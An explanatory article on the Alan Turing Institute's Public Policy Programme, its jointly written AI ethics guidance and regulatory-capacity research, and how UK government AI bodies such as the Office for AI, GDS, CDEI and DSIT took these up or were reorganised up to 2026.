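# The Alan Turing Institute's Public Policy Programme and UK Government AI Bodies

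## The programme and the government bodies it worked with

The Public Policy Programme began in May 2018 as a research programme of the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Its purpose was to help governments use these technologies well in making policy and running public services. Its researchers wrote official guidance on AI ethics with civil servants, carried out studies for public bodies, and worked alongside the new central government units that were forming AI policy. Those units changed name, size and parent department several times between 2018 and 2026. By 2026, none of the programme's main partners was still in its original place in government, and some no longer existed.

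### A charity with a public paymaster

The Alan Turing Institute, commonly called the Turing, is a charity and a company limited by guarantee, not a government agency. Its own profile, *The Alan Turing Institute*, lists six founding members in 2015: the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford and Warwick, University College London, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public body that funds research. The institute at first covered only data science. It added AI in 2017 after what it calls a stakeholder recommendation. A University of Manchester page, also called *The Alan Turing Institute*, says the recommendation came from government. If so, the government helped define the institute's field before the programme existed.

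The Turing receives public money indirectly. Parliament votes funds to a department, which passes a grant to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. EPSRC, one of UKRI's councils, then pays the institute its core grant. From 2023 to July 2026 this department was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's accounting officer statement of 14 July 2026 listed UKRI among its arm's-length bodies and the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory, as a joint venture, but did not list the Turing (DSIT, 2026).

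EPSRC, which is a founder of the institute and provides its core grant, also reviews it every five years. In its foreword to the review that EPSRC (2024) published, the Turing quoted the panel's finding of "strong evidence of the high-quality and impactful research work". A turbulent period followed, and at the end of November 2026 Times Higher Education reported in *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) that an academic review had found the institute on the right trajectory. UKRI says on its page *The Alan Turing Institute* that support from EPSRC and other partners lets the institute give government "independent, impartial, and trusted advice". That fairly describes the institute's legal position, but it also has reasons to be useful to the state that pays for it.

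### Why the programme began in 2018

The Turing launched the programme on 9 May 2018 under Helen Margetts, a political scientist who had directed the Oxford Internet Institute since 2011 and had written for years about digital government. In *OII’s Professor Helen Margetts to lead new programme* (2018), the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that government had been an early user of large computer systems in the 1960s and that public investment had contributed to the internet and the iPhone. It added that government now held a great deal of data but made too little use of it. The programme was to work with policy-makers on long-running "wicked" problems, develop ethical foundations for the use of data in policy, and restore government's place as a leader in technology.

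Margetts gave government's lack of expertise as a main reason for the programme. At the launch, she said that data science and AI "can be technically daunting for government" because they called for methods and skills that departments did not have. She added that they brought moral dilemmas and bias of a new kind. She was introducing her own programme, so her statement is limited evidence of a skills gap across Whitehall. But ministers were setting up two specialist AI bodies in the same year, which suggests that they saw much the same gap.

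The Turing was already working with several public bodies when the programme began. It was advising the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) on the new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. It was also working with the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on a framework for explaining decisions made by AI, and jointly funding five doctoral places with the Data Science Campus of the Office for National Statistics. The programme brought this work together under a director.

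Cosmina Dorobantu co-directed the programme with Margetts; both have since left. David Leslie, a professor of ethics, technology and society at Queen Mary University of London, directs research on ethics and responsible innovation at the Turing. He wrote the programme's 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety for the public sector, which the programme produced with the Office for AI and the Government Digital Service. He also co-wrote the explainability guidance that the Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing issued together in 2020. An ethicist was prominent in the programme because of how it understood its task. The Turing argues, on the website of its ethics training for civil servants, that governments can benefit from AI only if they put ethics and safety first. It also says there that public funds support all of the programme's research.

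### The bodies on the government side

The Office for AI led on national AI policy. It began in 2018 as a unit shared by DCMS and the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, and it moved to DSIT when ministers created that department from parts of both. In February 2024 the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told Parliament that the government would drop the office's separate branding because AI had become central to DSIT's wider work, according to UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology. The official page *Office for Artificial Intelligence* now contains only a notice that the office is part of DSIT's AI Policy Directorate. The notice is out of date because DSIT no longer exists.

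The Government Digital Service (GDS) builds digital services for central government and sets standards and guidance for other public bodies. It began in 2011 in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. In 2021 the government split GDS and gave strategy and policy to a new Central Digital and Data Office, according to UKAuthority's *Government digital functions move to DSIT*. Tracing the 2019 guide through government after 2021 therefore means looking at both bodies. Both moved to DSIT in July 2024, together with the Incubator for AI, a team that builds AI tools for government. The Central Digital and Data Office, which opened in April 2021, merged with GDS, the incubator and the Geospatial Commission in January 2025, according to the official page *Central Digital and Data Office*. The enlarged body kept the name Government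 Digital Service.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), also founded in 2018, was the body closest to the programme in subject. Unlike the programme, it was an expert unit inside government. It originally had an independent advisory board, whose work included anticipating gaps in the governance of AI and other data-driven technology. *UK government quietly disbands AI ethics advisory board* reports that the government had disbanded the board without an announcement by the time Britain was preparing to host the AI Safety Summit in 2023. Felicity Burch, the centre's executive director, described a more practical remit in an interview with Daniels (2023) in *Institutions of Innovation*. The CDEI gave organisations the tools and confidence to use data and AI responsibly, through guidance, research on public attitudes and methods of AI assurance, which means checking that a system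 works as its makers claim. With the Central Digital and Data Office, it also ran the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a format in which public bodies publish how their algorithmic tools work.

On 6 February 2024 the government renamed the CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Donelan said the new name described the work more accurately. In January 2025 the unit announced its break-up within DSIT in *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The public-sector work on responsible AI and algorithmic transparency went to GDS, AI assurance went to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the public-attitudes team went to Digital Inclusion.

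DSIT was created on 7 February 2023. It was responsible for nearly everything that concerned the programme: AI policy, the CDEI, sponsorship of UKRI and, from July 2024, the digital service. During the two years this arrangement lasted, a Turing researcher who wanted to change how government used AI could in principle have found every relevant official in one department.

| Body | Remit | Dates | Successor |
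|---|---|---|---|
| Office for AI | National AI policy | 2018 to February 2024 | AI Policy Directorate in DSIT |
| Government Digital Service | Digital services, standards and guidance | 2011 to the present | None; part of DCMS since July 2026 |
| Central Digital and Data Office | Strategy and policy for digital government | April 2021 to January 2025 | Government Digital Service |
| CDEI | Trustworthy use of data and AI | 2018 to January 2025, the last year as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit | Government Digital Service, AI Opportunities Unit, Digital Inclusion team |
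| DSIT | Science, innovation and technology | February 2023 to July 2026 | Cabinet Office, DCMS and the business department |

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on becoming prime minister in July 2026. *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) set out the new arrangement on 22 July. The Cabinet Office took responsibility for AI strategy, AI adoption across the public sector and the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI. Its AI Taskforce, inside a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, drives overall strategy. GDS moved to DCMS, which also took on telecoms and online safety. The business department took on science and innovation and became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST).

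Seven weeks later, the three ministers in charge, Louise Haigh, Jonathan Reynolds and Lisa Nandy, set out the details in a letter to Parliament, which showed that only part of AI policy had moved to the centre of government. In *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, Koopman (2026) reported for City AM that the business department would run AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while the prime minister's office and the Treasury would share an AI Economics Institute. Lord Vallance chairs the AI Taskforce. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, works for both the prime minister's office and the business department.

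The ministers admitted that a small number of policy areas and corporate functions still had no department, and expected to settle these by the end of September, according to *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (MLex, 2026). Some staff did not yet know where they would work. Responsibility for AI regulation became somewhat clearer on 23 September, when Narayan (2026) replied from the Cabinet Office to a parliamentary committee's questions about it. But on 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, wrote in a House of Commons letter, *AI and copyright* (2026), that it "remains unclear which minister and department have lead responsibility" for AI and copyright, and asked for an answer by the end of the month.

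In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Heloise Dunlop of the Institute for Government, a think tank, calls the change a mistake. She argues that DSIT could consider AI alongside other technologies and the government's own digital strategy, and that it had only just recovered from the upheaval of its creation. She notes that neither of the AI minister's two departments hosts GDS, which now contains the Incubator for AI. She also doubts that a move to the centre will speed up adoption, since GDS struggled to change departments' habits when it was in the Cabinet Office. The public policy scholar Rainer Kattel is less critical in *The Moving Ministry* (2026). Kattel argues that a British prime minister's ability to move a ministry easily is useful to a state that wants to learn quickly, although innovation also depends on stable organisations that build up expertise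 and trust over years.

For the Turing, Dunlop's worry looks the more pressing. The officials who would now write AI guidance with it are divided between the Cabinet Office and DCMS. Its funding comes through UKRI, whose sponsorship has passed to a third department, BIST, as Nandy and Reynolds (2026) confirmed on 9 September. The institute's access depends on knowing the right officials, and it now has to find them again in all three departments.

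### How an outside institute can influence a ministry

As a charity, the Alan Turing Institute cannot issue rules or instruct civil servants, but it can supply text, findings, people and arguments. It does this through a few channels, each of which leaves a different kind of evidence, some more reliable than others.

The most visible form of collaboration is guidance published jointly by the institute and a public body, which officials elsewhere in government can follow. Joint publication proves that officials approved the text, but not that a project team ever read it. A citation in later official guidance is better evidence of influence, particularly if that guidance adopts a procedure or distinctive wording and doesn't just link to the original. Recorded use is better still, such as a department naming the guidance in its own project documents or an entry in the algorithmic transparency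 records that mentions it.

In commissioned research, a public body sets the question and pays for the answer. The natural test of such research's influence on policy is whether the government adopted a recommendation from it. The recommendation has to come before the policy and be specific enough that officials are unlikely to have got it from somebody else. "Government should use AI responsibly" is too general to pass this test, but a proposal for a named body with a defined task could. A ministry also tends to commission work on things it already means to do, so agreement between a report and later policy may show the ministry's influence on the researchers.

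Grants are the easiest channel to document, because budgets record how much money moved and when, but they may also be the easiest to misread. Since the money goes from the state to the institute, a grant alone is evidence that the institute depends on government. It becomes evidence that the institute influences government when government funds something the institute first proposed, or keeps paying for an activity after the original grant has ended.

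Ideas also pass between the institute and government through people. Staff exchange covers temporary secondments, in which a researcher works in a department or an official works at the institute, and permanent moves between the two. A board seat gives an outsider a regular say in a public body's priorities. Appointment notices and dates show that someone was present, but minutes, a credited draft or a decision that changed after that person's advice would show their influence. The Turing advised DCMS on the CDEI in 2018, for example, but the launch announcement does not identify any feature of the new centre that came from the institute.

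The last channel is evidence to consultations, in which the government publishes a proposal, invites responses and then issues a reply. Anyone can respond, so a submission alone shows little about the institute's influence. The case for influence is strong if the government credits the institute's point in its reply and the final policy differs from the draft on that point, but weak if the reply only lists the institute among respondents.

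All of these tests are harder to apply in practice because government records move when departments are reorganised. The Office for AI's page has been reduced to a notice, and the CDEI's successor stopped updating its blog when DSIT split the unit up. If officials don't cite a piece of work after 2024, they may have rejected it, or the team that knew about it may simply have dispersed. It is safer to draw conclusions from a citation that remains. If officials in a new department who had no part in the original collaboration still send people to a document from 2019, they have probably chosen to keep it.

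## Guidance written with government

In June 2019 the government and the Turing published two documents together. Civil servants wrote a handbook for public bodies considering AI, and David Leslie wrote the 2019 guide, a longer companion text on ethics and safety. The Office for AI and GDS led the project and the programme contributed the ethics, according to the University of Southampton's *Using AI in the public sector* (2019), a notice from the week of publication. This is consistent with the credits in the January 2020 print edition of the handbook, the UK Government's *A guide to using artificial intelligence in the public sector*, which list two people from the Office for AI, ten from GDS and nobody from the Turing.

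Four of the handbook's five chapters cover what AI is, whether it suits the problem, and how to plan and manage a project. The fifth covers ethics and safety. In the contents list, officials describe this chapter as a summary of the Turing's detailed guidance and tell readers to refer to the full version when applying the recommendations. Leslie's full text remained a Turing publication under an open licence, but it gained a higher standing than an academic report normally has because officials had approved a summary of it and referred every reader to the original. The Turing has since called its text the government's "official" guidance, which is accurate for the chapter but slightly overstates the status of the full document.

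The officials kept the structure of Leslie's method, and often his wording, but left out much of the paperwork. Their chapter has no Stakeholder Impact Assessment and no Fairness Position Statement, two of the documents Leslie wanted project teams to produce. An earlier chapter keeps his Dataset Factsheet as something a team "may find it useful" to create.

No public body had to follow either document. The ethics chapter lists what a team "should" do. The binding rules in the handbook come from elsewhere. Data protection law applied to any project that used personal data, and central departments might need approval from GDS before spending money on AI. GDS regarded most AI projects at the time as "novel" and scrutinised them closely. It could have made following the ethics guidance a condition of approval, but the handbook contains no such condition.

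### Values, principles and records

Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, built the method in three layers, from general values down to daily record-keeping. The top layer consists of four SUM Values, so called because they "support, underwrite and motivate" responsible work: respect the dignity of individuals, connect with each other sincerely and inclusively, care for the wellbeing of all, and protect social values, justice and the public interest. Leslie took them from bioethics, which is mostly about protecting individuals, and from human rights. A team uses them at the outset to decide whether a project is ethically permissible. Where the values conflict, Leslie leaves the team to discuss how to weigh them.

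The next layer, the FAST Track Principles, addresses a gap in responsibility. If an official turns down an application, the applicant can ask that official for reasons. A computer model that does the same job cannot answer for itself, so people have to answer for every part of what it does. The four principles are fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Leslie separates accountability and transparency, which concern how people justify a system, from fairness and sustainability, which are qualities of the system itself. The first pair requires that somebody is answerable at each step, that the records allow an audit, and that the team can explain a particular decision in everyday language. Sustainability has an unusual meaning here, covering both the system's long-term effects on society and its technical safety.

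Fairness gets the most detailed treatment. The minimum standard is "discriminatory non-harm", and a team has to check for it in the data, the design of the model, the outcomes and the way staff use the results. For outcomes, Leslie lists six formal definitions of fairness and warns that they are not all compatible. Suppose a fraud detector catches the same share of frauds in two groups and wrongly flags the same share of honest claimants in each. If fraud is more common in one group, a flag there is more likely to be correct. The detector then meets two of the definitions, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, but fails a third, which requires flags to be equally reliable in both groups. Leslie asks the team to pick a definition that suits the case and to publish its choice in plain language in the Fairness Position Statement.

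Process-based governance turns all this into tasks for named people. For each governance action, the team writes down who is involved, at which stage it happens, when somebody must follow it up and how to log it. A digital process log brings these records together so that an auditor or a person affected by a decision can see how the team reached it. The amount of work should match the stakes, which Leslie illustrates by contrasting a spam filter with a system that looks for cancer in blood samples.

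The method makes a team's judgements visible, but a team could fill in every form and still build a harmful system. The 2019 guide made nobody outside the project responsible for checking, so the method's value depends on whether auditors, managers or the public read the records.

### A chatbot from prototype to live service

*Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a version of the method that The Alan Turing Institute prepared for the Department for Business and Trade, uses a worked example to show what the records are for. In the example, a department proposes a chatbot to help consumers and businesses find government reports and guidance. The chatbot would also translate material into seven languages, including Arabic, Bengali, French and Punjabi. An outside supplier has built the underlying model, which is then trained further on publications from GOV.UK, the government's website.

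Small business owners and civil servants test the tool. In English it usually finds the right document, and users prefer it to searching government websites. It is slightly less accurate in French, German and Spanish. In Bengali, Hindi and Punjabi it handles questions typed in Latin script poorly and makes errors of grammar and meaning. In every language it sometimes misses a publication the user requests by title and returns others that only mention it.

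Government digital projects pass through an alpha phase, in which a team builds and tests a prototype, and a beta phase, in which real users try the service. The table shows how the chatbot's team might fill in the records in the 2019 guide.

| Stage | Record | What the team would write for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Start of alpha | Stakeholder Impact Assessment, first version | Who is affected: fluent, non-fluent and non-English speakers. What could go wrong: a business acts on misleading information. Whether the project should go ahead. |
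| During alpha | Dataset Factsheet | Which GOV.UK publications the model learned from, how recent they are, what the supplier has disclosed about its own data, and how well the data cover each language. |
| During alpha | Fairness Position Statement | The chosen definition of fairness, such as similar accuracy in every language on offer, in words the public can understand. |
| Before launch | Stakeholder Impact Assessment, second version | Trial results against the first assessment, new concerns about South Asian languages, and dates for a public consultation and a reassessment. |
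| Beta | Stakeholder Impact Assessment, third version | Complaints, accuracy in live use, harms nobody expected, and what the team changed. |
| Throughout | Safety self-assessments and process log | Tests of accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, with the person responsible for each action and its date. |

The Turing rated the case green on a traffic-light scale, subject to six conditions. The department should offer translation only in languages where the chatbot is at least 95% accurate, give users a helpline number, make them accept terms of use, audit the system regularly, work on the weaker languages and put named staff in charge of monitoring. The green rating is generous, because the scale defines green as low risk and amber as requiring a team to reduce the risks before use, which describes the chatbot better. The records were still useful, because without results for each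 language the department would have seen only that the chatbot worked well in English.

### The workbooks and one department's version

Leslie had planned practical material from the start. The 2019 guide promised that a workbook with case studies and exercises would follow "shortly", but the series took more than four years to come out. In 2021 the National AI Strategy, the government's ten-year plan for AI, made updating and expanding the guidance a "key action", according to *AI Sustainability in Practice Part Two* (2024), one of the workbooks. The Office for AI and EPSRC helped to fund the work from 2021 to 2023, and several public bodies assisted. The Turing had announced the work two years before the government adopted it and helped to fund it, so the workbooks are a fairly clear case of the institute influencing government as well as serving it.

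Each of the eight workbooks covers one part of the method, with examples from a particular sector. Civil servants can use them to run workshops for their colleagues, who read the key concepts beforehand and work through exercises as a group. According to The Alan Turing Institute, its researcher Antonella Perini led the arrangements for trying out the programme with public bodies. UKAuthority reported the release of the first four workbooks: an introduction, two on sustainability and one on fairness.

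The team added exercises and also changed the method. It replaced the four FAST principles with six, under the acronym SSAFE-D: sustainability, safety, accountability, fairness, explainability and data stewardship. Safety, previously part of sustainability, became a separate principle. A summary diagram by The Alan Turing Institute (2024) places the records on a cycle of twelve stages, from planning the project to updating or retiring the model.

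The best-documented use of the method by a single department is at the Department for Business and Trade. Its leaders wanted clearer control over AI after advice from the Government Internal Audit Agency and the rapid spread of large language models. In October 2023 The Alan Turing Institute gave the department its own framework. A team that completes the process produces fourteen kinds of information, starting with a reasoned answer on whether the product is AI. These include intellectual property and how ready staff are to accept the system, which Leslie had not made separate records in 2019. Jason Kitcat, the department's director of digital, data and technology, called the approach "thoughtful, rigorous and rooted in public service values".

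This proves that a department wanted the method and that a senior official endorsed the result, but not that project teams then used it. The examples in the framework and the workbooks are teaching cases, and The Alan Turing Institute says those in the workbooks do not refer to specific AI projects.

The programme's 2020 guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, gives organisations practical advice on explaining AI-assisted decisions to the people they affect. Leslie and Briggs's accompanying workbook, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, applies the advice to machine learning in children's social care. The subject overlaps with the transparency principle of the 2019 guide, but this time the programme's partner enforces data protection law. Leslie had already pointed out in 2019 that fairness, accountability and transparency are legal duties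 wherever a system processes personal data. An organisation that could not explain its use of personal data might therefore be breaking the law, whereas the 2019 guide was only advice.

### How far public bodies used the guidance

*Artificial Intelligence and Public Standards*, the first outside assessment, was critical. It was published in February 2020 by the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethical standards. The committee counted three sets of principles for AI in the public sector: the Turing's SUM and FAST lists, the government's own Data Ethics Framework, and the principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. It was unclear how these fitted together, and the committee thought public bodies might not know which to follow. It asked the government to explain the standing of each, and to make the guidance from the Office for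 AI, GDS and the Turing easier to use and promote it widely. The workbooks were a reasonable answer to the request for easier guidance, but the Turing added slightly to the problem of competing principles by introducing another list, SSAFE-D.

The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, surveyed 87 public bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI and 70% were piloting or planning it. The guidance therefore had many potential readers by then, but these figures do not show how many teams opened it. The Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that public bodies had published only 33 records under the government's algorithmic transparency standard by that January. Central departments had to use that standard, which requires one form. They are unlikely to have been more diligent with the voluntary guidance, which requires half a dozen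 forms.

Leslie wrote in a Turing blog post that the 2019 guidance was "now widely used", but UKAuthority, which reported the remark, gives no figures. Defra's *Useful Links*, a page of AI resources from the environment department, lists both the handbook and Leslie's text. The Government Analysis Function's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) guidance, best practice and standards*, a list of approved guidance for government analysts, includes neither of them, nor any Turing workbook, and recommends the newer guidance from GDS instead. The evidence suggests that officials across government knew of the 2019 guide and some departments took it seriously, but nobody has shown that its use became routine.

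### What current guidance has kept

For ethics guidance, GDS now promotes the UK Government's *Data and AI Ethics Framework* (2025), updated on 18 December 2025. Its seven principles are transparency, accountability, fairness, privacy, safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability. Fairness, accountability and transparency were in FAST, but they were also in the earlier Data Ethics Framework and are common in AI ethics generally, so they are weak evidence of the Turing's influence.

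Leslie wrote in the 2019 guide that a team must "prioritise the technical objectives of accuracy, reliability, security, and robustness". GDS uses the same phrase, with "should" in place of "must". Both go on to call for testing, validation and re-assessment, and for oversight and control. Both also aim to make a project "accessible for audit, oversight and review", and distinguish the transparency of a process from that of its outcome. These similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence, though officials may have taken the passages from later guidance based on the 2019 guide rather than from the guide itself. GDS also links to the guide by name, along with the Turing's workbook on safety, its advice on engaging stakeholders and the guidance with the Information Commissioner's Office.

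The framework keeps part of process-based governance. Teams "must" now record all important decisions and maintain a process log. This wording is firmer than anything in the 2019 handbook, but the framework sets no penalty for teams without a log. GDS also suggests a factsheet for datasets and has added a self-assessment tool where teams can record their decisions.

GDS left out the SUM Values, the Fairness Position Statement and the Stakeholder Impact Assessment. It relies instead on assessments based on equality and data protection law, and on workshops with the people affected. This was probably sensible, because departments already carry out those assessments and have lawyers who deal with them. The drawback is that an equality assessment centres on protected characteristics such as age and race, while Leslie's form also had questions about autonomy, human connection and future generations.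 GDS has moved many of those concerns to the principle of societal impact. Sustainability now means energy, water, raw materials and electronic waste, which the 2019 guide barely covered.

| Element of the 2019 guide | Position in the current ethics framework |
|---|---|
| SUM Values | Dropped as a set |
| Fairness, accountability, transparency | Kept, with more on equality law and suppliers |
| Sustainability | Split into safety, societal impact and environmental sustainability |
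| Process log | Kept, in firmer wording |
| Dataset Factsheet | Kept as a suggestion |
| Stakeholder Impact Assessment | Replaced by equality and data protection assessments and workshops |
| Fairness Position Statement | Dropped; teams choose suitable fairness measures |

The AI Playbook, the general handbook that the UK Government (2025) published in February 2025, draws less on Leslie. It grew out of a January 2024 framework for generative AI, and its ten principles build on the five in the 2023 white paper. One principle covers ethics, law and responsibility together. Several others are about running a project well, such as choosing the right tool, involving commercial staff early and having the necessary skills. The Playbook does share the 2019 guide's general approach, which is that teams should consider ethics from design to deployment, keep people in control at the right stages and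 document how they review a system.

The acknowledgements name 37 organisations, including 19 central government bodies, four technology companies and five academic institutes, one of which is the Turing. The list doesn't show what each organisation contributed, and the Turing may have contributed a great deal. But officials credited it with no particular part in 2025, whereas in 2019 they had told readers that a whole chapter summarised its work. By 2025, government had its own people to write about AI ethics and was seeking advice from a wider range of outsiders. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service invited applications for a Responsible AI Advisory Panel of experts in ethics, technology and policy, and planned the panel's first meeting for March 2026.

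## Research and standards work commissioned or funded by government

Government also paid the programme for research and for work on technical standards. The Office for AI commissioned the Alan Turing Institute's *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2022) to find out how regulators could cope with AI and whether they needed to share skills and resources. It proposed a hub run by an independent body, and ministers published their own plan the following year.

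### The case for a shared hub

The UK had chosen to leave AI to its existing regulators, while the European Union was proposing a single set of rules. A medicines or aviation regulator therefore had to understand AI well enough to regulate it in its own field. In their 2022 report, Aitken, Leslie and colleagues called this "regulation of AI". They also studied regulators' own use of the technology, which they called "AI for regulation".

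The researchers first designed a survey to track how ready every UK regulator was, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. No complete list of regulators existed, so they compiled one, which ranged from the Bank of England to the Farriers Registration Council, which registers people who shoe horses. They then piloted the survey and interviewed staff at large, medium and small regulators. A working group convened by the Information Commissioner's Office commented throughout. The published summary does not give the number of interviews. The method was suited to finding out what regulators thought they lacked, but less suited to measuring those gaps, because officials who hope for more money have a reason to overstate them.

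The interviews pointed to gaps at three levels. At system level, regulators did not coordinate enough, although one company's use of AI could fall within several remits. At organisational level, regulators lacked what the researchers called "absorptive capacity", the ability to take in new knowledge about AI, share it internally and use it. At participant level, staff, including senior staff, needed more training. Gilbert + Tobin reports that interviewees stressed the organisational gap most and largely blamed it on weak leadership.

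Regulators unanimously opposed a single AI regulator. They also opposed a coordinating unit inside government, which they thought might threaten their independence. Existing forums covered only some regulators and had no secure funding. Aitken and colleagues therefore proposed an AI and Regulation Common Capacity Hub. It would map risks, look for gaps in regulation, scan for future developments, train staff, build shared AI tools and bring regulators together with industry and civil society. Regulators would join voluntarily, and government would help to pay. One model was PEReN, a French centre that supplies data science skills to the regulators of digital platforms.

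In its proposal, the Alan Turing Institute specified a politically independent host that was an established centre of excellence in AI, with technical and non-technical expertise and links to researchers at home and abroad. Probably no British organisation fitted this description better than the Turing itself. Regulators favoured an independent research body and saw academic institutions as a "safe space" for frank discussion, but they were speaking to researchers from such an institution. The proposal may still have been right, but government had reason to treat it as partly a bid for work.

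### What the white paper adopted

The UK government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, gave existing regulators five principles to apply, at first without a new law. It said, "Our research has highlighted different levels of capability among regulators". The footnote names only the Turing's study, but introduces it with "Including but not limited to". Officials had also done their own analysis of a small group of regulators and found that some were well prepared while others wanted help.

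The wording suggests that officials had read the Turing's report closely. They wrote that regulators needed to "assimilate and share this knowledge throughout the organisation", which closely matches the researchers' definition of absorptive capacity. The phrase "common pool of expertise" appears in both the white paper and the summary of the Turing's report. Officials suggested such a pool as one way to fill the gaps, and asked in the consultation whether a pooled team of AI experts would be the most effective way. The alternative was to build on collaboration between regulators, including the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), whose members are the CMA (the competition regulator), the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom.

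It is less clear where the government got the central functions, the tasks it thought somebody had to do for the whole economy, such as assessing risks, scanning for new developments and monitoring whether the framework worked. Several match the Turing's list for its hub. However, some of the more than 130 responses the government received to a 2022 policy paper also suggested a "Centre for AI Governance" that would map risks, analyse gaps, scan for new developments and supply training. The white paper does not identify who suggested this. The Turing may have been among them, or several organisations may have reached the same fairly obvious list.

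The government went against the Turing's advice on who should run these functions. It would deliver them itself at first, working with regulators and other organisations, so that it could monitor and adjust the whole system. It conceded that there "may be value in a more independent delivery" in the longer term and promised to consider whether an independent body would do better. Regulators had told the Turing that they did not want a unit inside government. The government responded in the white paper that the new arrangements would support regulators "without undermining their independence".

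### Money for regulators, and a different hub

*A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government's February 2024 consultation response, put the central function inside DSIT. A new team there would monitor risks across sectors and consult on a national register of AI risks. A steering committee of officials and regulators was due by spring 2024.

The government announced £10 million to improve regulators' skills by funding research and practical tools, which the regulators could develop jointly. Split evenly among the fourteen regulators that ministers had asked to publish AI plans by the end of April, this would be about £700,000 each. The funding was welcome but small compared with the £80 million the government announced on the same day for nine AI research hubs. UKRI also promised to improve links between regulators and the research it funds, and the government's response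 named the Turing as one of several sources of expertise. This gave the institute a supporting role in the government's plan, much smaller than running a national hub.

The regulators' plans showed that the gaps remained. The trade association techUK noted that the medicines regulator had about three full-time staff working on AI as a medical device, with 7.5 expected a year later, and that the Equality and Human Rights Commission said it lacked the capacity for its new duties. Some regulators have since built their own skills. The rail and road regulator, ORR, has an AI policy, guidance for staff and a tool that finds overlooked evidence in large sets of documents for its asset management team (ORR, 2026). The Turing wanted regulators to build such tools together, but ORR developed this one for itself.

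The AI and Digital Hub, a government-funded pilot that the DRCF opened in 2024, served a different purpose, giving free, informal advice to innovators whose products might fall under more than one regulator. It grew out of an earlier advice project led by the Information Commissioner's Office, so its similar name is weak evidence that the Turing influenced it. The white paper's plan for an AI sandbox, in which regulators help firms bring new products to market, came from a review by Sir Patrick Vallance.

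The DRCF published its lessons from the pilot on 10 October 2025. According to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, it concluded that such a service could offer significant value to innovators and regulators, and planned to widen its reach. The DRCF was judging its own project, so it had reason to be favourable. It says in *What the UK Told Us About AI Adoption and Digital Regulation* that it has since launched a Thematic Innovation Hub and is working on a Digital Regulatory Library, a single source of regulatory information for firms. Schemes like these may also help regulators learn about AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of UK AI regulation, says that sandboxes give agencies without much technical expertise some experience of AI in real use.

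| Proposal in the Turing's 2022 report | Official response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A hub hosted by an independent body | Government to run the central functions first and consider an independent body later | Central function set up inside DSIT |
| A common pool of expertise | Offered as an option in the 2023 consultation | £10 million for regulators announced in 2024 |
| Risk mapping, gap analysis and horizon scanning | Included in the central functions | Risk team recruited in DSIT; risk register planned |
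| Better coordination between regulators | Support for the DRCF | Steering committee planned for spring 2024 |
| Shared training and AI tools | Funding for tools; UKRI to link regulators with researchers | Gaps still reported in 2024; ORR developing its own tools by 2026 |
| A point of contact with industry and civil society | Funding for the DRCF's advice service | Pilot for innovators, followed by the Thematic Innovation Hub |

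*What does the government's white paper consultation response mean*, a Turing blog post by Thomas and Krook from the week of the response, says that the institute's research "informed the government's approach to regulatory capacity for AI". The claim is partly fair, since the white paper cites the report and borrows some of its language about what regulators lacked. It is much weaker on the remedy, because the government rejected an independent host, at least for the time being, and funded regulators rather than a shared institution. The post also says that regulators would need more than £10 million.

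According to an announcement, the Turing was turning the research into a self-assessment tool for regulators to check their readiness against the white paper, and was examining more closely what large language models would require. The Turing could do this without a decision from ministers, and it would have put the original survey to good use. The announcement does not show that regulators adopted the tool. In July 2025 a national contact point added the original report to the OECD's international database of AI policies, where the entry, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI* (2025), has the status "Inactive – initiative complete".

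The government's choice of DSIT as host has worked out badly, because the department ceased to exist in the July 2026 reorganisation. An independent hub would have avoided that upheaval but would still have depended on a department for money.

### The AI Standards Hub

The AI Standards Hub, launched in 2022, helps businesses, public bodies and individuals use technical standards for AI and take part in writing them. A technical standard is an agreed, generally voluntary method for doing something, such as measuring bias in a model. The Turing leads the hub in partnership with the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, and the National Physical Laboratory, its measurement institute. DSIT funded it. The Turing's Florian Ostmann, who co-wrote the 2022 report on regulators, told a House of Lords committee that he led this work and that it came out of the National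 AI Strategy, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

In its white paper, the UK government proposed that regulators first encourage general standards that suit any use of AI, such as those on managing risk. They would then add standards on particular problems such as bias or transparency, and finally standards for a single sector. For example, the financial regulator could promote a standard on reducing bias for credit scoring, and the equality regulator could promote the same standard for software that scores job candidates. A small regulator could refer firms to an existing method instead of inventing its own. BSI led UK work on international standards for AI terminology, data and bias.

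The hub has produced practical tools and guides, and research on how standards could put the white paper's principles into effect. Thomas and Krook point out that many respondents to the government's consultation praised the hub. Praise from people who follow AI policy is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of whether firms changed their products.

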